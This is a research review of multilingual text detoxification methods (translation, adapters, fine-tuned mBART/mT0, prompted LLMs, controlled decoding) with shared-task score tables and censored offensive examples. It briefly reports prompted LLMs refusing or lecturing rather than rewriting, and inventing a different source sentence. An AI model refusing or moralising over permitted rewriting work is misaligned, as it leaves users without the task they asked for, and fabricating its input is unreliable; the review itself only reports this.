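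Zero-shot methods can outperform training on translated data, which is often treated as their upper limit. In Chirkova and Nikoulina's question-answering test, mT5-base scored 59.4 with careful zero-shot training and 53.9 with translated data. The data was unusually hard to translate, since a one-word answer could turn into a short sentence. In summarisation, the model scored 8.0 with zero-shot training and 8.5 with translated data.

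Alimova and colleagues' Tatar system, Tatoxa, is the strongest recent case for training on translated pairs. They fine-tuned NLLB on Russian and Tatar text and used it to translate several Russian detoxification corpora into Tatar. They kept the 38,380 pairs in which both halves had a LaBSE similarity of at least 0.7 to their Russian originals. They then trained mT0-XL, a version of mT5 already fine-tuned on many tasks, on these pairs.

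Tatoxa reached an automatic J of 0.680 on the team's 701 Tatar sentences. An mT0 detoxifier without this training scored about 0.54, and the same kind of model fine-tuned on 400 human-written Tatar pairs scored 0.56. Translation doesn't account for all of Tatoxa's gain, because the system also generates 180 candidates for every sentence and picks the one that scores best on neutrality and similarity. It measures similarity with LaBSE, as the final SIM score does, and neutrality with an XLM-R toxicity classifier that is very similar or identical to the one behind STA. In RUSSE-2022, choosing outputs by their automatic scores raised those scores but did not improve human ratings. Alimova and colleagues report no human ratings of Tatoxa's output and no score without the selection step, so the value of the translated pairs alone is unknown.

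Their transfer results are also less clear than their conclusion suggests. They fine-tuned the mT0 detoxifier on 400 pairs from one language at a time. Training on French pairs gave a J score of 0.557 on Tatar, almost the same as the 0.560 from Tatar pairs, although they describe transfer as falling significantly short of native data. Russian gave 0.490 and English 0.479. Twelve of the 14 other languages gave scores below the 0.535 to 0.537 listed for mT0 without further training, though that may not be the same model. Protasov (2024), in *PAN 2024 Multilingual TextDetox*, found fine-tuning on combinations of similar languages promising, but Alimova and colleagues had no other Turkic language to try.

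A little good data in the target language may be needed in any case, as Philippy, Guo and Klein (2026) argue from experience with Luxembourgish in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They treat such data and transfer as complements, since each works better with the other.

### Multitask training

Dementieva and colleagues also trained mBART on paraphrasing and translation alongside detoxification. The English pairs train the model to remove insults, while the paraphrases and translations keep it writing Russian and connect the two languages. This approach resembles Xue and colleagues' remedy of mixing in the pretraining exercise, but the extra tasks are closer to detoxification because they produce whole sentences with the same meaning as the input. The method needs paraphrases and translations for training, but afterwards the model runs only once per comment.

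One of its results looks wrong. In the published table, the English row for multitask training has exactly the same SIM and FL scores as the Russian row. The two languages have different scoring networks and test sentences, so two exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Somebody probably copied the values from one row to the other by mistake. Until someone recalculates the scores, the English multitask row shouldn't count for or against the method.

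### An adapter between two frozen halves

The last of the 2023 methods freezes both the encoder and the decoder and trains only a small network between them, called an adapter. In its usual form, an adapter computes

A(h) = h + W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · LN(h)),

where h is the list of numbers that the encoder produces for one token. LN rescales the list, W₁ compresses it to a shorter one, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W₂ expands the result to its original length. The adapter then adds this correction to h. If W₂ is all zeros, nothing changes, so training starts close to the original model and learns only a difference.

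Here the correction has to move the representation of a toxic sentence towards that of a neutral one. If "idiot" and its Russian equivalent have similar representations, as hoped, a correction learned from English should also work on Russian. The decoder can then write the Russian sentence as before, because training has not changed it. This approach benefits from the similarity between languages that Li and Murray blame for failures. The difference is that a language token can still control which language the decoder writes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the decoder.

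Adapters also have few parameters to train. mBART uses lists of 1,024 numbers, and if an adapter compresses them to 64, W₁ and W₂ together have about 131,000 parameters, compared with mBART's 680 million. At run time, the model rewrites the text in one pass, without a translator.

In the 2022 study's failed experiment, mBART with added adapter layers mostly copied its input. Those adapters learned to represent a language from news text, whereas this one learns the task, so the two results don't conflict.

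### Which method do people prefer?

For transfer from English to Russian, Dementieva and colleagues scored back-translation and the adapter automatically and had people rate 50 sentences from each.

| Method | Model runs per comment | Automatic J | Human J | 95% interval for human J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 3 | 0.347 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| Adapter | 1 | 0.303 | 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.83 |

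Back-translation scored slightly higher on the automatic metrics, but human raters accepted only 20 of its 50 rewrites, compared with 36 of the adapter's 50. The sample is small, but the Wilson intervals for the two acceptance rates don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Translation errors probably account for part of it. A comment that has been translated twice can be non-toxic, fluent and roughly on the same subject but make a different claim. Such text easily passes checks based on classifiers and sentence embeddings, but a person who compares it with the original will reject it. Even the improved Russian SIM of 2023 correlated only weakly with human judgments of single sentences.

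The adapter may also be close in quality to a model trained on Russian pairs. In the same study, raters found 16% of ruT5's rewrites still toxic, so its human J was at most 0.84, which is just outside the adapter's interval. This makes the adapter the best-supported way to detoxify Russian without Russian pairs, although the evidence covers only 50 sentences and one language pair. Automatic J favoured the slower method, even though its rewrites were worse.

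### Detoxifying and translating in one step

Dementieva and colleagues also studied rewriting toxic text in one language as neutral text in another. This could be useful in a chat between people who don't share a language.

The simple solution is to run two models in sequence, a detoxifier and a translator. Detoxifying first is the natural choice whenever the source language has the better training data. If the source is English, an English detoxifier gives the translator clean text with little profanity to mistranslate. Translating first would leave the translator to handle the insults and would require a detoxifier for the target language.

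A single model can translate and detoxify in one step if it is trained on pairs of toxic English and neutral Russian text. Developers can make these pairs from ParaDetox by translating only the neutral half of each pair. This is safer than translating the whole corpus for ordinary Russian detoxification, because the toxic half stays in the original English and no swear words need to be translated.

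If such a model copies an English insult, it produces an obvious foreign word. It can still translate the insult faithfully, as translation models learn to do. The toxicity and fluency measures have to suit the output language, and SIM has to compare text across two languages, as LaBSE can. An English-only similarity network would give a perfect Russian rewrite a poor score.

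## Results in more languages and against large language models

Outside English and Russian, researchers usually have a few hundred pairs per language, or none. In these languages, multilingual encoder-decoders also compete with large language models (LLMs), which can rewrite a sentence from an instruction and a few examples without fine-tuning.

The new pairs come from the ParaDetox procedure or from hired native speakers following similar rules. The share of toxic texts that people could rewrite varies widely, according to counts from *MultiParaDetox*, from the nine-language study by Dementieva and colleagues, and from Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues' *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (2025).

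| Language | Toxic texts considered | Rewritten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 2,700 | 2,122 | 79% |
| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,000 | 72% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Spanish | 720 | 337 | 47% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Japanese | 3,488 | 600 | 17% |

Much of this variation comes from where the texts were found. The Ukrainian team used a list of swear words to search tweets, and such words are often easy to take out. The Japanese texts came from an anonymous forum, where many posts were toxic throughout.

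### Ukrainian and Spanish

*MultiParaDetox* compares three ways of building a detoxifier for a new language: fine-tuning mBART on pairs in that language, fine-tuning it on a machine translation of the English ParaDetox, and prompting a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. The automatic scores are below.

| Language | System | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | mBART, local pairs | 0.759 | 0.929 | 0.725 | 0.511 |
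| Ukrainian | mBART, translated pairs | 0.506 | 0.900 | 0.678 | 0.309 |
| Ukrainian | Llama 2, prompted | 0.900 | 0.349 | 0.669 | 0.210 |
| Spanish | mBART, local pairs | 0.576 | 0.858 | 0.483 | 0.239 |
| Spanish | mBART, translated pairs | 0.407 | 0.861 | 0.619 | 0.217 |
| Spanish | Llama 2, prompted | 0.949 | 0.284 | 1.000 | 0.269 |

Local pairs help a lot in Ukrainian. In Russian, J is 0.492 for local pairs, 0.333 for translated pairs and 0.195 for Llama 2, the same order as in Ukrainian.

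The paper says that models trained on its data beat the alternatives by a wide margin, but in Spanish Llama 2 has the highest J. The paper also calls the content of Llama's Spanish output random, so the high score isn't a real win. The Spanish scores are also not very reliable. Every published pass rate is a multiple of 1/118, which suggests that the test set has only 118 sentences and that about 220 toxic sentences were left for training.

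### Nine languages with human ratings

PAN's 2024 contest covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. Each language had 400 pairs for training and 600 toxic sentences for testing, and teams could also use the large English and Russian corpora. The organisers' baseline was mT5-XL, fine-tuned on the 3,600 training pairs from the nine languages.

People then rated 100 rewrites per language from each system. The contest's human J multiplies the three average ratings, so it isn't the share of acceptable rewrites. The table gives human J for some of the entries that Dementieva and colleagues report.

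| Language | Human references | LLaMA-3, prompted | mT0-XL, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5, prompted | Kimi, prompted | Delete | mT5-XL baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.470 | 0.677 |
| Spanish | 0.794 | 0.834 | 0.726 | 0.833 | 0.768 | 0.551 | 0.472 |
| German | 0.715 | 0.889 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.774 | 0.574 | 0.635 |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.534 | 0.598 | 0.341 | 0.838 | 0.426 | 0.435 |
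| Arabic | 0.823 | 0.741 | 0.819 | 0.629 | 0.442 | 0.649 | 0.627 |
| Hindi | 0.965 | 0.863 | 0.683 | 0.732 | 0.340 | 0.653 | 0.601 |
| Ukrainian | 0.902 | 0.686 | 0.840 | 0.734 | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.416 |
| Russian | 0.797 | 0.839 | 0.760 | 0.784 | 0.709 | 0.491 | 0.399 |
| Amharic | 0.852 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.489 | 0.611 | 0.629 | 0.608 |
| Average | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.681 | 0.654 | 0.560 | 0.541 |

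The winning team used LLaMA-3 for every language except Amharic, where it switched to a fine-tuned mT0-XL, the instruction-trained version of mT5.

Fine-tuned mT0 scored only 0.033 below the winner, a gap that is hard to trust. One team's Russian output scored within 0.002 of the mT5 baseline's on every automatic measure, so the two sets of rewrites were probably almost identical. Yet raters gave one a J of 0.502 and the other 0.399. Averaging over nine languages removes some of this noise, but probably not enough to separate the top two systems.

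The mT5 baseline did badly, scoring below simple deletion of listed words in six of the nine languages (the overview's text names five and misses Spanish). In Russian, raters found its output less toxic than the source nearly every time but accepted the meaning of only 44% of its rewrites, so leftover insults weren't the main reason for its low score. Another team fine-tuned the same size of mT5 on the contest's pairs and averaged 0.639, so the baseline understates what the model can do.

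Prompted LLMs also gave uneven results. Five teams prompted LLaMA-3, and their average scores ranged from 0.516 to 0.774. Whether LLaMA-3 beats mT0 therefore depends heavily on the prompt and the choice of examples.

### Where BART and ruT5 stand

Human raters in the contest also scored the outputs of BART and ruT5 alongside those of LLMs. The back-translation baseline does not need to translate English text, so its English output comes directly from BART. One team used the released ruT5 detoxifier for Russian.

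| Language | System | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Kimi, prompted | 0.965 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.907 |
| English | GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.890 |
| English | mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 0.973 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.832 |
| English | BART | 0.941 | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.725 |
| Russian | LLaMA-3, prompted | 0.986 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.838 |
| Russian | mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 0.953 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.759 |
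| Russian | ruT5 | 0.958 | 0.770 | 0.920 | 0.678 |

By 2024, good prompted LLMs had overtaken both older models, mainly because they kept the meaning more often. The small differences in STA are weak evidence of how many insults remained, because this contest also counted a milder insult as an improvement.

### mBART, mT0 and translated pairs

For their nine-language study, Dementieva and colleagues fine-tuned two versions each of mBART and mT0. They trained one on 400 human-written pairs in each language and the other on 400 English pairs translated into the other languages. The table gives the automatic J scores.

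| Language | mBART, human pairs | mBART, translated pairs | mT0, human pairs | mT0, translated pairs | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.339 | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.447 |
| Spanish | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.107 | 0.341 | 0.319 |
| German | 0.409 | 0.392 | 0.244 | 0.356 | 0.362 |
| Chinese | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.175 |
| Arabic | 0.397 | 0.365 | 0.356 | 0.331 | 0.456 |
| Hindi | 0.171 | 0.142 | 0.150 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
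| Ukrainian | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.040 | 0.254 | 0.328 |
| Russian | 0.321 | 0.359 | 0.119 | 0.283 | 0.255 |
| Amharic | 0.204 | 0.178 | 0.097 | 0.142 | 0.270 |
| Average | 0.282 | 0.291 | 0.168 | 0.261 | 0.302 |

mBART scores higher with human pairs than with translated pairs in five languages, though by only 0.002 in Ukrainian. Translated pairs give a higher average only because of English, where the pairs presumably needed no translation. Without English, the averages are 0.276 for human pairs and 0.272 for translated ones, effectively a tie.

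The researchers attribute the better results from human pairs in some languages to cultural nuance that translation loses. The component scores suggest instead that the mBART trained on human pairs did better there because it copied more of the source. In eight of the nine languages, the mBART trained on translated pairs removed more toxicity and kept less of the source. In Russian, for instance, its STA was 0.601 against 0.455, and its SIM was 0.885 against 0.937.

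*MultiParaDetox* found the opposite, with far more local pairs in Russian and Ukrainian. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that the translated set repeats the same 400 edits in every language, so a model trains on each edit nine times, which helps when data is scarce.

Both mBART versions score lower on average than Delete, so this comparison is between two weak detoxifiers. The researchers chose mBART over mT0 because of these scores, which looks like a mistake given the contest results. On the same test sentences and automatic scale, one team averaged 0.445 with mT0-large and another averaged 0.523 with mT0-XL. Those teams had additional data and better filtering, but the researchers' mT0 scores of 0.002 in Chinese and 0.040 in Ukrainian look more like failed training than a limit of mT0.

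The study also lists a GPT-4 system prompted with a few examples, with an average score of 0.324. Its overall and component scores match those of the contest's GPT-3.5 entry in all nine languages. The two rows must describe the same outputs, so one of the model names must be wrong.

### Fifteen languages in 2025

PAN's 2025 contest kept the nine languages and added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. Each new language had 600 test sentences and no training pairs. The main baseline was the mT0-XL system that human raters had ranked second in 2024.

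Nobody rated the 2025 systems by hand. Dementieva and colleagues report automatic scores and scores from a small Llama model, which they fine-tuned on earlier human ratings to act as a judge.

| System | Nine languages, automatic | Nine languages, judge | Six new languages, automatic | Six new languages, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.643 | 0.720 |
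| DeepSeek, prompted, best of several rewrites | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.609 | 0.691 |
| mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4, instruction only | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples | 0.636 | 0.768 | 0.578 | 0.718 |
| o3-mini, instruction only | 0.562 | 0.676 | 0.484 | 0.559 |
| Delete | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.525 |
| Duplicate | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.482 | 0.429 |

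Automatic scores fall in a narrow range, because returning every sentence unchanged already scores nearly 0.5. Even so, mT0 did well in the languages it was trained on. Four teams scored higher, but two of them built on the same mT0 model and gained about 0.001. The only noticeable gain, 0.010, came from the Gemma and DeepSeek systems.

The Gemma system's lead may be smaller still. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes sampling three rewrites and keeping the one with the highest joint score against a human reference. A real user has no such reference, and if the team did this on the test set, the score is inflated. On the development data, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.650 in the nine languages with instructions and examples alone, below mT0, and 0.692 after fine-tuning.

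The DeepSeek team came first in the judge's scores without fine-tuning, so the overview's conclusion that prompting alone appears insufficient is true of a bare instruction but not of all prompting. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, tied with mT0 in the judge's scores for the nine languages and was well ahead in the new ones. A few good examples seem to have improved its rewrites much as fine-tuning improved mT0's.

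The overview also states that GPT-4 clearly outperformed mT0 in the new languages. But their average automatic scores in the overview differ by 0.007, and mT0 scores higher in Italian, Tatar and Hinglish. The judge's scores are higher for GPT-4 in every new language except Tatar, which gives the claim some support.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and o3-mini from January 2025, and the models on sale at the end of 2026 are far stronger. GPT-4 did worse than a fine-tuned mT0, but that result compares only those two models and doesn't establish a limit on what prompting can do today.

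### Do LLMs make different errors?

The Llama 2 outputs in *MultiParaDetox* fail in ways that BART and mBART rarely do. In one Spanish comment, the writer asks people to leave a friend alone but calls the friend a slur for disabled people. Llama 2 replied in English with a lecture about derogatory language. It then suggested asking others not to joke about "my friend who has intellectual disabilities", which takes the slur literally. The fine-tuned mBART wrote "please leave my friend alone".

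Llama 2 was instructed not to add comments. When given a Ukrainian sentence meaning "No one gives a f*ck about your opinion" to soften, it produced a paragraph about how people can hold different views. For a crude Russian question, it invented a different source sentence in English and politely rewrote that instead.

mBART's errors in the same examples are the familiar ones. It deleted the insult at the end of a Spanish football comment but left a swear word in the middle. In Ukrainian, it turned "sorry for being such a wh*re" into "sorry for being so stupid".

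None of these studies reports a rate of outright refusals. They were evidently a problem, since the 2024 winner used a version of LLaMA-3 altered to prevent them.

The judge's component scores from 2025 show a clear difference for later models. Each cell below gives the toxicity score, where an unchanged sentence gets 0.50, followed by the content score.

| Language | mT0-XL | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
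| English | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Spanish | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| German | 0.91 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.99 / 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.81 |
| Arabic | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.75 |
| Amharic | 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.83 |

Outside English, o3-mini removes more toxicity than mT0 but also loses more of the message. GPT-4 does the same to a lesser degree, except in Amharic and Hindi. In Hindi, it loses content without removing more toxicity. mT0 tends to err by leaving toxic content in. The LLM pattern was extreme in Kimi's Hindi output in 2024, which human raters judged almost perfectly fluent and non-toxic but faithful to the meaning only 36% of the time.

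Rewording freely helps when the offensive word is part of an idiom. Dementieva and colleagues give the sentence "everyone s got that single issue that represents the burr up their a*s". Both mBARTs returned it almost unchanged, and the English BART cut it off after "burr up". The prompted GPT model wrote "everyone has that one issue that bothers them".

Fine-tuning an LLM on pairs brings back some of the older errors. The Gemma system replaced a French word meaning roughly "b*tches" with "idiots", and it did much the same with an Italian obscenity. Any model could learn to do this from training pairs that soften insults, though "idiots" may also come from Gemma's pretraining.

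### Pairs written by language models

LLMs can also write the training data for smaller models. SynthDetoxM contains 16,000 pairs in German, Spanish, French and Russian. The toxic sentences come from existing collections, and open-weight LLMs wrote the neutral versions. The paper reports that models trained on these pairs outperform models trained on the human-written *MultiParaDetox* data.

The 2025 contest was a harder test of this idea. One team trained on human pairs, SynthDetoxM and further synthetic pairs made in the same way. Its automatic average in the nine languages was 0.628, below mT0's 0.675. The judge also put it behind mT0 on average but ranked it first in Russian, one of SynthDetoxM's four languages. Dementieva and colleagues don't report a score for the same model trained without the synthetic pairs, so the results don't show that those pairs caused its low average.

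A detoxifier can also generate training pairs for a new model. A 2024 team fine-tuned mT0-XL on human pairs, used it to rewrite additional toxic sentences, and filtered the results. The team then trained a new mT0 on the human pairs and the filtered rewrites. In Arabic, raters gave this system 0.885, compared with 0.823 for the human references.

The Gemma team did something similar for the languages without pairs, and also translated the 3,600 human pairs into the six new languages. The development score for those languages rose from 0.592 to 0.642 over the later training stages. The risk is that a model that misses an insult will write a pair whose neutral half still contains it.

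### Errors that grow when a language is rare

Amharic, spoken mainly in Ethiopia, shows most clearly what happens when a model has read little of a language.

- GPT-3.5 mostly copied. Raters in 2024 gave its Amharic output 0.99 for content but 0.515 for toxicity, where 0.5 means no more and no less toxic than the source.
- One LLaMA-3 entry broke down. It kept the meaning in 25% of cases and passed on fluency in 31%.
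- Gemma wrote nonsense. When the team read 150 of its Amharic rewrites, roughly 30% were ungrammatical or empty of meaning, although it had trained on 400 human pairs.

mBART-50's pretraining included no Amharic at all, and its J of 0.204 there is below the 0.217 for returning the input. The mT5-XL baseline had seen some Amharic in pretraining. Raters gave it 0.608, better than several prompted LLMs managed.

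Translation makes the problem worse, because the text is translated out of the weak language and then back into it. Under the 2025 judge, back-translation through the English BART had a J of 0.054 in Tatar and 0.139 in Hinglish, while returning the toxic sentence unchanged scored 0.421 and 0.387.

Word lists are still useful in such languages. The best Tatar entry combined mT0 with a list of replacement words and reached an automatic J of 0.617, against 0.580 for mT0 alone. Many obscene words in Tatar are borrowed from Russian, which probably helps both the lists and a model trained on Russian pairs. The later Tatoxa system reached 0.680, but on a different set of Tatar sentences, so its score isn't directly comparable.

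*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* reports that grouping the 15 languages by how much text and data they have accounts for two thirds of the variation in the Gemma system's scores. With so few languages, this figure is only a rough guide, and related languages also scored alike.

### Errors that come from local ideas of offence

The Gemma system left "vale pico", a vulgar South American phrase for "worthless", in two Spanish comments. A lack of training data can't explain this, because Spanish is plentiful in pretraining. In one of the comments, the writer complains fondly that "mi perra" (my dog) has run off with a stuffed toy. "Perra" can also mean "b*tch", and the system changed the harmless "mi perra" to "my girlfriend".

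What counts as an insult also differs between languages. Dementieva and colleagues had GPT-4 list the offensive words in each corpus, and native speakers checked the lists. Animal names are common insults in Hindi and Amharic. German comments contain invented compound words that demean refugees, and Chinese comments use slang for men who flatter women or think too highly of themselves. None of these insults corresponds to an English swear word, so they would rarely appear in training pairs translated from English.

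The right way to detoxify a phrase also differs between languages. Chinese annotators rephrased 84% of the toxic phrases and deleted 14%, while Spanish annotators rephrased 26% and deleted 60%. In one Chinese example, "old double standard dog" became "someone who always views things with a double standard", though in English deleting "dog" would have been enough to make it polite.

In Hebrew, the difficulty is deciding what counts as toxic. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* reports that the test data mixes insults with partisan hatred and ordinary political disapproval. The system sometimes removed legitimate criticism and sometimes left hostility in place. Pretraining on more Hebrew text wouldn't settle which of these kinds of text a detoxifier should remove.

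Some apparent failures are the classifier's errors. In 2024 it gave the human-written Chinese rewrites an STA of 0.27 and the Hindi ones 0.37, while human raters gave them 0.96 and 0.98. A team that tuned its Chinese system to score well on that classifier would have trained it to change sentences that Chinese readers already found inoffensive.

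## Methods that steer the rewrite more directly

A model fine-tuned on pairs has no setting for how much to change, so it edits roughly as much as the people who wrote the pairs did. If it leaves too many insults in place, a developer can only train it for longer or find different pairs. Other methods add some control over the next word, which words the model may change, the training signal, or the choice among several finished rewrites. Most remove more toxicity by automatic measures. Their effect on meaning is less certain because people have rated the rewrites from only some of these methods, and rarely both with and without the added control.

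### Weighting the next word by style

ParaGeDi, which *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021) introduced, needs no toxic-neutral pairs. A T5 paraphraser proposes the next word, and a second language model, based on GPT-2, scores how each option would affect the style. The second model has learned from toxic and neutral text, each with a code that names its style. It can therefore give any text two probabilities, one as neutral writing and one as toxic writing. If Pₙ(v) and Pₜ(v) are these probabilities for the text so far followed by the word v, and both styles are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the text is neutral:

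s(v) = Pₙ(v) / (Pₙ(v) + Pₜ(v)).

ParaGeDi multiplies this into the paraphraser's own probability:

P(v) ∝ P_para(v) · s(v)ʷ.

The exponent w sets the strength of control, and at w = 0 the output depends only on the paraphraser. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the output so far is "The mayor told us this" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Paraphraser alone | s | w = 1 | w = 8 | w = 8, s capped at 0.7 |
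|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "person" | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| "hero" | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The formula selects "person" when control is weak and "hero" when it is strong, even though the paraphraser gave "hero" a probability of only 4%. This happens because strong control keeps favoring nicer words even after the insult has been ruled out. With "hero", the rewrite is polite but says the opposite of what the writer meant.

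ParaGeDi limits this with an upper bound on s. In the last column, "person" and "hero" both reach the bound, so the choice between them again depends on the paraphraser, while "idiot" is still excluded.

Tests of the real system show both problems. With w = 1, style accuracy was only 0.56, with a similarity of 0.80. Weak control fails when the paraphraser gives the insult a much higher probability than the alternative. If the probabilities in the example were 0.90 for "idiot" and 0.08 for "person", "idiot" would still score higher at w = 1, by 0.090 to 0.056. Without the upper bound, style accuracy rose to 0.99, but similarity fell to 0.35.

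Even with the bound, human raters in the ParaDetox study found that ParaGeDi kept the meaning in only 41.5% of cases. The paraphraser probably contributes to this, since it also rewords harmless parts of the sentence.

MaRCo tries to leave those parts alone. Hallinan and colleagues trained one copy of BART on a million non-toxic comments and another on 100,000 toxic ones. MaRCo hides each word of the input in turn and compares the two models' predictions for the gap, P⁺ (non-toxic) and P⁻ (toxic):

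dᵢ = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It then divides each distance by the sentence average and masks every word above 1.2. Because the threshold is relative, even a harmless sentence will usually have a word or two above it.

Masking a word doesn't condemn it, though. An ordinary BART reads the full sentence while the two trained copies read the masked one, and MaRCo combines their raw scores (logits) for each possible next word:

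P(v) = softmax(z(v) + α₁z⁺(v) − α₂z⁻(v)).

If the two copies disagree only slightly, the ordinary BART puts the original word back.

The published weights can't be right as printed. With the values given for the microaggressions data, α₁ = 1.5 and α₂ = 4.25, wherever all three models give words the same scores, the combined scores would be 1 + 1.5 − 4.25 = −1.75 times the original, and MaRCo would pick the least likely word in the vocabulary. But MaRCo copies harmless words correctly, so the two weights are almost certainly swapped.

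On that data, MaRCo's BERTScore against the source was 0.954, between condBERT's 0.964 and ParaGeDi's 0.929. Crowd workers flagged 9.3% of its rewrites as ungrammatical, slightly fewer than for the other two. They also compared the systems on toxicity, but nobody asked them about meaning, and the published examples suggest that this matters:

- "Your brother is such a girl!" becomes "Your brother is such a great guy!"
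- "no fats no fems", a phrase that excludes people from dating, becomes "no fats no additives".

The first is much like "hero" in the worked example. The second removes one of the two exclusions and turns the other into something about food.

### Marking the words to change

Another way to protect the harmless words is to decide in advance which words the model may change. Ilya Gusev's *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing* describes the two-step system behind the lewis entry at RUSSE-2022.

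1. A tagger, based on a Russian BERT, marks each word as keep, replace or delete, and marks places where something new should go in. Gusev got the training tags by comparing toxic sentences with their human rewrites.
2. ruT5 fills the gaps. It reads the gapped sentence together with the original, so it has access to the word it is replacing.

For the sentence about the mayor, the tagger should mark "idiot" as replace and everything else as keep. ruT5 then has to write only "person", so it cannot change "Friday" to "Monday".

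The second step is unnecessary when no word needs replacing or inserting, which was the case for 238 of the 875 test sentences (27%). This is roughly consistent with Dementieva and colleagues' finding that 23% of Russian edits are deletions. Because it can skip the second step for these sentences, the system needs less computation than an ordinary ruT5.

Gusev had crowd workers rate 200 rewrites before the official evaluation. These are the human scores from both rounds, in percent.

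| Ratings | System | STA | SIM | FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusev's, 200 sentences | ruT5 baseline | 83.5 | 87.0 | – |
| Gusev's, 200 sentences | lewis | 94.5 | 81.5 | – |
| Official, 875 sentences | ruT5 baseline | 79.1 | 82.2 | 92.5 |
| Official, 875 sentences | lewis | 82.4 | 79.1 | 84.6 |

In both rounds, lewis removed more toxicity and kept less of the meaning. But the official differences in STA and SIM are only about three points each and could be due to chance. The drop in fluency, nearly eight points, is too large to be due to chance. Gusev didn't ask raters about fluency, so the first round couldn't have revealed it.

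Russian grammar may explain some of the drop. Replacing a noun can require a new adjective ending, so the tagger sometimes has to mark the adjective too. If it marks only the insult, ruT5 can't correct the ending. An ordinary ruT5 can correct it because it writes the whole sentence.

Gusev blames most failures on the gap filler, but the cause of one is less clear. A writer complains that carpenters in Russia are "f*cking bad", and the output ends at "carpenters in Russia", without the complaint. Either the tagger deleted the words or ruT5 filled the gap with nothing. The output also keeps "Рашка", a derisive name for Russia that is lost in the published English translation, which has "Russia".

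A large language model can be told which words are toxic and still be free to change others. The Gemma system in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* gets a list of the toxic words found in each sentence, three similar example pairs and instructions to work in four steps. The paper reports that the examples raised automatic J by 0.081 and that basic step-by-step instructions raised it by 0.088, but it gives no human ratings. In the comparison described earlier, Kyungwon Park's raters preferred general rewrites to ones that concentrated on marked words, so a better automatic score is weak evidence that people would like the result.

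### Filtering the training pairs

Developers can also change what the model learns, most simply by leaving bad pairs out of the training data. Sushko (2024), in *PAN 2024 Multilingual TextDetox: Exploring Different Regimes For Synthetic Data Training*, started with PAN's 400 human-written pairs per language and removed every pair whose neutral half scored below 0.6 on the toxicity measure or whose halves had a similarity below 0.6. Sushko then fine-tuned mT0-XL for one pass on the remaining pairs.

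| Training pairs | STA | SIM | ChrF | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human pairs | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Filtered human pairs | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.477 |
| Filtered human and synthetic pairs | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.481 |

STA rises with no loss in SIM, but the toxicity classifier that filtered the pairs also calculates STA, so some of the gain may come from learning that classifier's biases.

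The filter kept 84 of 400 Chinese pairs, and Sushko concluded that only a quarter of the neutral sentences were non-toxic. The classifier was more likely at fault, since it also rejected most of the contest's human-written Chinese rewrites, which human raters accepted. So the filter probably discarded many good pairs. With little Chinese data left, Sushko resorted to deleting listed words. The Chinese output received a human J score of 0.47, against 0.43 for the Delete baseline.

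*SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2024) describes the mT0 system that came second in the same contest's human evaluation. The team translated ParaDetox into eight languages and filtered the result more strictly. They kept a pair only if the toxic text scored above 0.9 for toxicity, the neutral text scored below 0.1, and both translations had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the English. This left about 40,500 of roughly 157,600 pairs, including only 1,323 of 19,700 in Amharic.

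Filtering suits translated pairs better than human-written ones. Translation had made many toxic sentences neutral and many neutral ones toxic, so there were more real errors to catch. Wrongly rejecting a pair also matters little when thousands remain.

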